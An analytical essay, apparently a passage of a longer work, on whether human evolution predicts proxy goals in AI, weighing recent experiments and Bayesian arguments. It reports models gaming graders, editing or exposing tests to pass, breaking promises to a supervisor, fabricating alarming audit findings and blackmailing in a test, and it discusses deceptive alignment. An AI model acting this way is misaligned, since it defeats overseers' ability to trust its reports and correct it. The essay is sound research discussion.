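### A hint that is right half the time

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model, with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, each question came with a remark that another person had suggested one of the options. The researchers varied how often this suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, but rewarded the model only for giving the right answer. Each run used 1,600 questions with eight answers to each, and the researchers repeated every run three times.

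They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or trained without hints, were hardly affected.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose there are four options, the hint is right with probability h, and the model has to guess because it can't do the sum. The hinted answer is then right with probability h, and each of the other three is right with probability (1 − h)/3.

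| How often the hint is right | Reward for following it | Reward for choosing another option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Following the hint pays only when the hint is right more than a quarter of the time, which fits the results.

The 50% case is the most surprising, because half of the training questions contradicted the proxy and the grading was always correct. A model that did every sum properly would have scored twice as high as one that copied the hint. In CoinRun, contrary evidence in 2% of levels made a large difference, but here the model still learned the proxy with contrary evidence in 50% of questions. This is probably because running to a coin is about as easy as running to a wall, while arithmetic is much harder for a very small model than copying a letter. The result therefore supports the step in the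 causal chain where training reaches a proxy first because it is easier. A larger model, or a run of more than 100 updates, might have learned the arithmetic and stopped following the hints.

The experiment also weakens the narrow account a little. The model could read the question and had seen plenty of arithmetic, so it had some idea of what a right answer was. That did not help when working out the answer was too difficult. But following a hint is only a way of answering, and the experiment doesn't show that the model wanted to agree with anyone.

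Soubki and colleagues describe these changes with the Price equation, the biological formula from which Frank derived his general law of learning. Let T be the average level of some trait in the model's answers, s the amount of the trait in a particular answer, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Whether a given answer follows the hint doesn't depend on which version of the model produced it, so Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. For example, suppose 40% of answers follow the hint and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely. The share rises to 48%, and the covariance is 0.08. In the experiments, the equation closely matched the measured changes. However, Soubki and colleagues say that it accounts for changes between two versions of a model and doesn't forecast them.

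The equation reveals a likeness between reinforcement learning and natural selection that a comparison with simple gradient descent misses. If no answer ever shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread, however useful it would be, as Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things the model already does some of the time, just as selection needs inherited variation. The likeness is not exact, because changing a network's parameters can also produce behaviour that nobody has sampled. Still, the obstacle in the narrow account, a lack of variation in the desire for the objective, could have a counterpart in AI training. That depends on whether models sometimes think about reward before training has rewarded them for it.

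### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Some trained models reason about how to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) quotes early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model doing this. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wanted to know whether such reasoning affects what a model does. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a model that pursues reward and a model that pursues the developers' intention behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intend.

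Their method changes what the model believes about the grader:

1. They write thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
2. They train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
4. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare the style of the code.

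Suppose the first copy believes that the grader wants double quotation marks and uses them in 80% of programs. The second believes that the leadership wants them and the grader doesn't, and it uses them in 30%. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how much more the model follows the grader's preference than the leadership's. The grader and the leadership are given opposite preferences because a model with information only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them.

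Højmark and colleagues did this at four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, in a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the users, the leadership and European Union law as training went on. When they set those three against one another, the gaps changed much less. The shift toward the grader was pronounced on two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven on the other two.

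They also used documents about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so it was already behaving as if the grader rewarded only finishing the task.

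To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one known authority and tried to identify it using the method. This mostly worked, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They then tested two models trained by another group, the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests meant to check their code. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

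The evidence that pursuit of reward grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get the method to work, so they had warned that a negative result might only mean that the invented documents were not good enough. The warning is reasonable, but so much adjustment also gives researchers more chances to stop when they see what they expected. The test on Redwood's models partly answers this concern, because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them.

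Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some models come to act on what they predict the grader will reward, but not that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

### Whether a reward-seeker is like an organism that wants fitness

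Højmark and colleagues call the reward process an undesirable proxy, meaning that it differs from what the developers intended. In the evolution analogy, however, reward corresponds to fitness, so a model that pursues reward has no proxy goal and is like a human who wants fitness itself. If the late version of o3 pursues reward, then training gave it the kind of goal that evolution did not give us, and the analogy's conclusion is false for that model.

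The developers still have a model that breaks promises when it predicts that lying will be rewarded. This danger differs from the one that humans illustrate, and the remedy that worked in CoinRun would not remove it. Moving the coin helped because pursuing the proxy then earned less reward than pursuing the objective. A model that pursues reward and predicts the grader correctly never earns less than a model that does what the developers want, so no training case can count against it.

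More varied training may even make the pursuit of reward more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a simpler model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant however unlikely it is at the start.

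Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model is at first a million times more likely to use a trick that suits its current environment than to reason about what the grader wants. The two work equally well, and each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.1. If all 200 rounds take place in one environment, both strategies gain equally and the odds stay at a million to one. If the rounds are split evenly among four environments, each trick gains from only 50 rounds, while reasoning about the grader gains from all 200 and ends up favoured by about 1.6 to 1. With ten environments, it is favoured by about 28 to 1. The calculation assumes that whatever the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over completely to the others, which probably overstates the transfer.

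Humans also evolved in very varied conditions, and wanting descendants would have been useful in all of them, but the variety was evidently not enough to produce that desire. On the narrow account, this was because of the missing concept of fitness and the other obstacles, and the o3 results are roughly what that account would predict for a system without those obstacles. The results are also compatible with the broad account, on which a system can sometimes learn the objective even when a proxy would do equally well in training.

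However, a model might try to please the grader in order to stop training from changing a proxy goal it already has, as in deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake, because the behaviour is the same as long as a grader is present. The term "reward" is also imprecise. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of goals that are plausible for the same reasons, mainly that they are simple and need no roundabout planning. Wanting a high score and wanting to be the kind of model that training preserves would usually lead to the same actions. Similarly, a person who wanted many children and a person who wanted many copies of their genes would behave much alike until they had the chance to adopt, which would serve only the first goal.

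### Training one model by mutation and by gradients

The comparison of equations left open whether the optimiser affects which proxies a large network learns. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, come close to testing this. They trained the same language models with standard reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies, a form of neuroevolution. In each round the computer makes 30 copies of the model and adds small random numbers ε to all the parameters of each copy. It scores the copies and then moves the original towards those that did well:

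θ → θ + α × (average of Zε over the copies)

Here Z is how many standard deviations a copy's reward is above or below the group's average, and α sets the step size.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers, using either GRPO, a common form of gradient-based reinforcement learning, or evolution strategies. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color" that was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A larger penalty prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without such a penalty, and did not produce nonsense in any of the four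 runs with each setting.

Four runs are a small sample. If evolution strategies produced nonsense a quarter of the time, four clean runs in a row would still happen about 32% of the time. Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations as hypotheses. The first is that GRPO adds randomness at every word, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that exploits the reward. The second is that evolution strategies reward a region of similar networks, and a trick that works for one exact set of parameters may fail for similar networks. This resembles the finding that populations with high mutation rates may evolve towards genotypes that most mutations barely harm.

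The nonsense answers scored well on the reward as written, so they are not evidence of a proxy goal. The experiment shows that the optimiser can affect how readily a model exploits a badly chosen reward, which is related to the dispute over the analogy but distinct from it. A more direct test would be to train the CoinRun agent by both methods and see whether both versions run past the coin.

Qiu and colleagues also trained models to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The smallest model solved 0.1% of these puzzles before training, at most 0.5% after reinforcement learning, and 14.4% after evolution strategies. They explain that reinforcement learning had almost no good answers to strengthen, while random changes to the parameters could create a model that gave some. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning depends more than evolution strategies do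 on what the model already does. In that respect it is more like natural selection, which works on existing variation.

Neither method works through a genome. To test Pope's objection, researchers would need to evolve a short program that builds a network and its reward signals, let each network learn for a long time, and then select among the programs. They could then check whether these networks' goals strayed further from the objective than the goals of networks trained directly by gradient descent.

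### Tracing bad behaviour to its cause

Advocates of the analogy often cite misbehaviour in models that companies have built. Two recent cases show how much work it takes to find out where it came from.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe an Anthropic project to train a model to investigate other models for hidden faults. Their first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, and their second was for finding a fault the researchers had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. Someone who saw only the finished auditor might have thought it had acquired a drive to raise the alarm, much as humans acquired a drive to eat sugar.

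The rewards are enough to explain why the auditor fabricated alarms, because doing so could earn it a high score. Rosu and Wang changed the reward so that a judge compared two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing wrong with them in the training to keep false alarms low. With half of the training devoted to such models, the auditor did slightly better than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the quality of its audits and rarely raised a false alarm. The badly chosen reward explains the behaviour equally well whether the first auditors wanted reward, wanted to find something alarming, or had only picked up a habit of writing alarming reports, and we still don't know which was the case.

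The second case comes from Google DeepMind. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of the company's Gemini model that had learned to answer questions only by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The model tended to express negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail among the behaviours that they think fit alien drives.

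Deleting the examples that showed the bad behaviour worked surprisingly poorly as a remedy. Engels and Nanda traced the blackmail and the confusion about dates largely to the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of questions, leaving them out made no difference, but having a different teacher answer them removed the behaviour. Something in the way the first teacher wrote must have carried the behaviour, but they can't say what. The negative emotions depended less on the teacher.

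Gemini seems to have blackmailed because it learned from a model that did. This counts against explaining the case by a proxy goal that arose during Gemini's own training. But the teacher model's tendency to blackmail also needs explaining. It could have come from human writing, a poor reward, or a proxy goal of the teacher's own.

Most reports from outside a company offer less to go on. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. At least four explanations are possible, and each would have different evidence in its favour:

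| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Badly chosen reward | Similar cheating earned high scores in training |
| Pursuit of reward | The model cheats more or less depending on what it believes the grader rewards |
| Imitation | The cheating is present before reinforcement learning, and goes away when the source of the examples changes |
| Proxy goal | The model tries to make tests pass even when it knows that nobody will reward it, and the examples it imitated don't explain this |

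More than one of these explanations may be true. For instance, training might have rewarded cheating by mistake and so left the model with a lasting desire to see tests pass. Evidence for a proxy goal is the hardest to collect, because the model must believe that nobody is grading it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

METR could observe the cheating, but most of the evidence in the table requires access to earlier versions of the model and to its training data, which normally only the developer has. Engels and Nanda could find out where Gemini's blackmail came from because they worked at the company that trained it.

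## How much a known difference lowers confidence in the conclusion

Critics have pointed out differences between evolution and training. If we accept them all, how far we should lower our estimate of the probability that AI systems will have proxy goals depends on how strongly the analogy supported that conclusion to begin with, and on how each difference affects that support.

### Three strengths of support

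Some analogies show only that an idea is worth investigating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pharmacologist Schaumann, who in 1934 was testing compounds similar in structure to morphine for relief of spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, as morphine does. A curved tail is slight evidence about pain relief in humans, but it was a good enough reason to test the drug, and the tests showed that it did relieve pain.

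Other analogies make a conclusion somewhat more probable. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew about the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then relied on the large number of facts that the hypothesis explained. An analogy can also make a conclusion highly probable, as when engineers measure water in pipes to predict the stresses in a structure.

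Passing Bartha's test establishes only the weakest of these, that an argument deserves our attention. On the mechanism reading, proxy goals in AI are at least more probable than they would otherwise be, and Yudkowsky writes as if they were highly probable. Others who worry about AI are more cautious. Max Harms, commenting on an exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the book's critics, that the comparison is informative in some ways but of limited value.

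On the usual account, we revise probabilities when we learn something new, but everyone in this debate already knew that people use contraception, so it isn't obvious how an analogy can raise a probability. One answer, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that analogies help set the probability we start from, before any testing. An advocate who has already considered humans when choosing a starting probability can't raise it again for ice cream and again for sperm banks, because these illustrate a fact already included.

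### Why the number of differences is a poor guide

David Hume held that any departure from similarity between two cases weakens the evidence in proportion. But nobody can say what the proportion is, because differences, like similarities, have no natural unit. For example, a critic could list the small genome, genes' indirect control over the brain, and the lack of room in the genome for a list of the brain's connections. These differences overlap so much that lowering our confidence separately for each would count much the same obstacle three times.

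Some differences should have no effect on confidence in the conclusion. Evolution used carbon compounds and AI training uses silicon chips, but no account of human proxy goals depends on the chemistry. Other differences make the conclusion more likely. Deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training so that its goals won't be changed, has no counterpart in human evolution. If it occurs, it makes proxy goals harder to remove, which supports the conclusion but doesn't make the analogy any stronger.

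How much a difference lowers confidence depends on how it bears on the explanation of human proxy goals. A critical difference removes all the support that the analogy gave, and a secondary one removes only some of it. If we don't yet know whether AI training shares a feature, our estimate should already allow for the chance that it doesn't, and should change only when we find out.

### An example with numbers

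All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose we think the broad and narrow accounts of human proxy goals equally likely, so each has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.5. If the broad account is right, the probability that an advanced AI system will have proxy goals is 0.8. If the narrow account is right, and training has none of the obstacles that it mentions, the human case tells us nothing about AI. We then fall back on a background probability, which covers every other reason to expect proxy goals. Let this be 0.2. The total is

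0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Now suppose we learn of a secondary difference, perhaps that developers catch some proxies and train them away, and it lowers 0.8 to 0.7. The total becomes

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

Suppose instead that biologists find good evidence for the narrow account, and our credence in it rises to 0.8. Then

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The second discovery matters much more than the first, although it only changes which of the known differences between humans and AI are critical. The secondary difference would have had to lower 0.8 to 0.44 to have the same effect.

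A general formula shows why. Write b for our credence in the broad account, p for the probability of proxy goals if it is right, and q for the background probability. The total is bp + (1 − b)q, which is the same as

q + b(p − q)

The second term is what the analogy adds. A secondary difference lowers p, and evidence for the narrow account lowers b. A critical difference on the broad account makes p equal to q, so the term is zero.

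| What we learn | b | p | Total | Added by the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A secondary difference | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Evidence for the narrow account | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Both of these | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A critical difference on the broad account | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last row the analogy has failed completely, but the probability of proxy goals is still 0.2, because defeating an argument removes a reason for its conclusion without supplying a reason against it. If experiments on networks led us to raise the background probability to 0.5, the total would be 0.56 even with a credence of only 0.2 in the broad account. That is higher than the total we started with, although the analogy adds only 0.06 of it.

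The probability p already includes our uncertainty about unsettled features. Suppose that, on the broad account, the probability of proxy goals is 0.9 if nothing corrects them in time and 0.2 if something does, and we put the odds at six to one that nothing will. The weighted average of the two probabilities is 0.8, the figure we began with. If we then learned that nothing corrects proxy goals, as we had thought likely, the total would rise only from 0.5 to 0.55. If we learned that something does, it would fall to 0.2.

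The example also shows how hard it is for the analogy to make its conclusion highly probable. Even someone certain of the broad account would assign a probability of only 0.8 to proxy goals of any kind, including harmless ones. If three in ten systems with proxy goals had dangerous ones, a 0.5 probability of proxy goals would mean a 0.15 probability of dangerous ones.

### Pope's weights and his imagined car company

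Pope estimated how much different kinds of evidence should influence our expectations about the goals of AI systems. He gave about 60% of the weight to how individual humans learn their values, about 4% to how evolution shaped human values, and the remaining 36% to other sources, including economics, politics, game theory, the ecology of microbes and current results in machine learning. He said he had not considered the figures very deeply. He later added that he had learned more about deep learning and had shifted his weights quite a lot towards results in machine learning.

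Some of Pope's reasons for ranking evolution so low have nothing to do with differences in mechanism. Human evolution happened once, long ago, and researchers are unsure which pressures acted on which traits, whereas they can watch and even experiment on people who are learning now. These are good reasons to expect more from studying childhood, but they don't give a way to convert a weight into a probability. If we simply replaced the credence of 0.5 in the example with Pope's 4%, the total would be 0.224, barely above the background. But a weight for a kind of evidence is not a credence in an explanation, so this gives only a rough idea of how little he thought evolution should matter.

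Pope went further in April 2023. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he imagines engineers trying to build reliable cars. Someone warns that their cars may start to explode when they become more powerful, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope concludes that other car makers can learn "~zero lessons" from the company, and that trying to could even do harm. For instance, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

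The rule behind the story is that if we understand the mechanism that produced an outcome, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting that outcome for AI. Pope applies the rule mainly to the sudden jump in human abilities, which he thinks happened because culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned. He treats the gap between human goals and fitness the same way.

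Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, which predict a case from what usually happens in similar cases. He argued that the mechanism in one case never applies exactly to another, yet people still learn from the comparison. He also questioned the story of the company that used landmines as hubcaps. If that company had come to dominate the market and had built the best cars in the world until recently, we could learn something from it about how far to trust car makers in general.

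The objection about reference classes goes too far, because Pope's rule applies only when we know the mechanism and know it is absent. People mostly use reference classes when they don't know the mechanism. Someone can predict that a new restaurant will probably close within five years, because many do, without a detailed theory of why restaurants fail. If they knew that a law that no longer exists had caused all the earlier failures, they would be right to ignore those failures.

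Pope's rule is sound, but the argument from human evolution doesn't meet its first condition. We know exactly why the cars exploded, but we're much less sure why humans lack a strong desire for fitness, and it is still disputed whether the broad or the narrow account is right. Treating the human case like the car case would mean giving the narrow account a credence of 1, which would bring the total in the example down to 0.2, but nobody has the evidence to justify that credence.

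Pope made a better argument in reply to Mowshowitz. An observation supports a general cause only if it would have been less likely without that cause. He thinks humans would have gone through a sudden jump in ability whether or not learning systems generally do, because the peculiarities of evolution and culture guaranteed it. The same reasoning applies to proxy goals. If the broad and narrow accounts both make human proxy goals almost certain, then the human case can't favour either account, and our credence in the broad one has to come from somewhere else. If we instead thought the obstacles in the narrow account would produce proxy goals only half the time, the human case would raise our credence in the broad account from 0.5 to two thirds, and the total would rise to 0.6.

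Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that humans had mainly pursued their genetic fitness and that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years. He says it would seem crazy not to expect something different from AI in that case, so what we actually observe must also be evidence about AI. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible.

They can both be right. Suppose someone was 98% sure, before looking, that creatures like us would have proxy goals, and would have lowered their estimate for AI by 30 percentage points if they had found otherwise. Finding what they expected should then raise that estimate by only about 0.6 of a point, because the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. The human case is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but it is very weak evidence for someone with Pope's expectations. Mowshowitz accepted later in the exchange that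 if enough causes guaranteed the human outcome, people should discuss those causes directly instead of citing the outcome. He added that most people don't find the causes obvious until they have looked at the outcome.

### Whether direct evidence has replaced the analogy

A more recent criticism is that the analogy is out of date. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, published in January 2026 by a writer who posts as peralice, compares two arguments about wars. The first is that the next war to break out will probably have fewer than a million casualties, because most wars have. This is a reasonable starting estimate, though we might adjust it for modern weapons or for a particular conflict that seems likely. The second uses the same reasoning to conclude that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million. That would be absurd, because we already have evidence from that war,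 and even uncertain estimates of its casualties are far more informative than an average over other wars.

In peralice's view, the analogy with evolution might have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005. Researchers can now train networks and observe how they behave in unfamiliar conditions, and peralice considers even poor evidence of that kind much better than a comparison with evolution. The essay accepts that the human case shows that goals can differ from what selection favors. It doesn't argue that AI is safe, and it partly agrees with the conclusion that advocates of the analogy want to reach.

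The evolution analogy seems unnecessary for networks that researchers have tested. Moving the coin tests whether the CoinRun agent seeks coins, and human evolution adds nothing to the result. The analogy also seems unnecessary for causal steps that experiments can isolate, such as whether training settles on an easy proxy before a harder objective.

But advocates of the analogy mostly want to predict systems that nobody has built. Experiments on today's networks are not direct evidence about those systems in the way that the casualty estimates are direct evidence about the war in Ukraine. The drug tests are a closer comparison. After the mice, researchers tried meperidine on rats, rabbits and dogs before they gave it to people. Each test gave direct evidence about one species and a basis for an argument from analogy about the next. Experiments on current networks are likewise the source of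 an argument whose target is future networks, and Bartha's questions about critical features apply to that argument too.

Present AI systems are a much better source than human evolution in most respects, because they probably share with future systems gradient descent, training on human writing and developers who can intervene. But present and future systems may differ in features that matter a great deal, such as whether a system can tell when people are testing it or can prevent them from retraining it. A commenter on *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* thinks the comparison with evolution is excellent if people use it carefully and sparingly. The commenter accepts that enough detailed knowledge of deep learning would make the comparison unnecessary, but doubts that we have enough yet.

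Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose experiments suggest a probability of 0.6 for proxy goals in systems like those tested, and we think there is a 70% chance that future systems will be like them in every respect that matters. If they are not, we use the probability we would have assigned without the experiments, which was 0.5 with the analogy and 0.2 without it.

With the analogy: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57
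Without it: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

The analogy added 0.30 before the experiments and now adds 0.09. If we thought there was only a 20% chance that future systems would be like those tested, it would add 0.24. So how far direct evidence replaces the analogy depends on how well results carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether results on older models held for newer ones.

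Even these figures may be too favourable to the analogy, because a future system that differs from today's networks need not be any more like a human. A system that hides its goals from its developers, for example, would differ from both the CoinRun agent and early humans. Advocates need to identify some respect in which humans are the better guide. The best candidate is that humans became able to remake their surroundings to suit their own desires, and their behaviour diverged furthest from fitness after they did. No network tested so far has had that much power. The human case is therefore relevant to what a very capable system would do with a proxy goal, but it helps little in judging whether the system would have one.

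Replacing the analogy with direct evidence would not necessarily favour the optimists. In its *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI publication Transformer criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for making too little use of the growing experimental evidence that many of their concerns have begun to come true. On that view, the evolution analogy is one of the weaker arguments for their conclusion.

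Some people would keep the analogy for teaching, whatever its value as evidence. Peralice thinks this is a mistake, because if the comparison is too weak to support the conclusion, the people it convinces only have the impression of understanding how AI works. When a friend asked for a better analogy, peralice had none to offer. The objection may be too strict, since a student who learns only that goals can differ from what selection favors has learned something true. The analogy becomes a problem if the student also takes a degree of confidence from it, because the story of sugar and contraception is just as vivid whether it supports a probability of 0.8 or 0.2.
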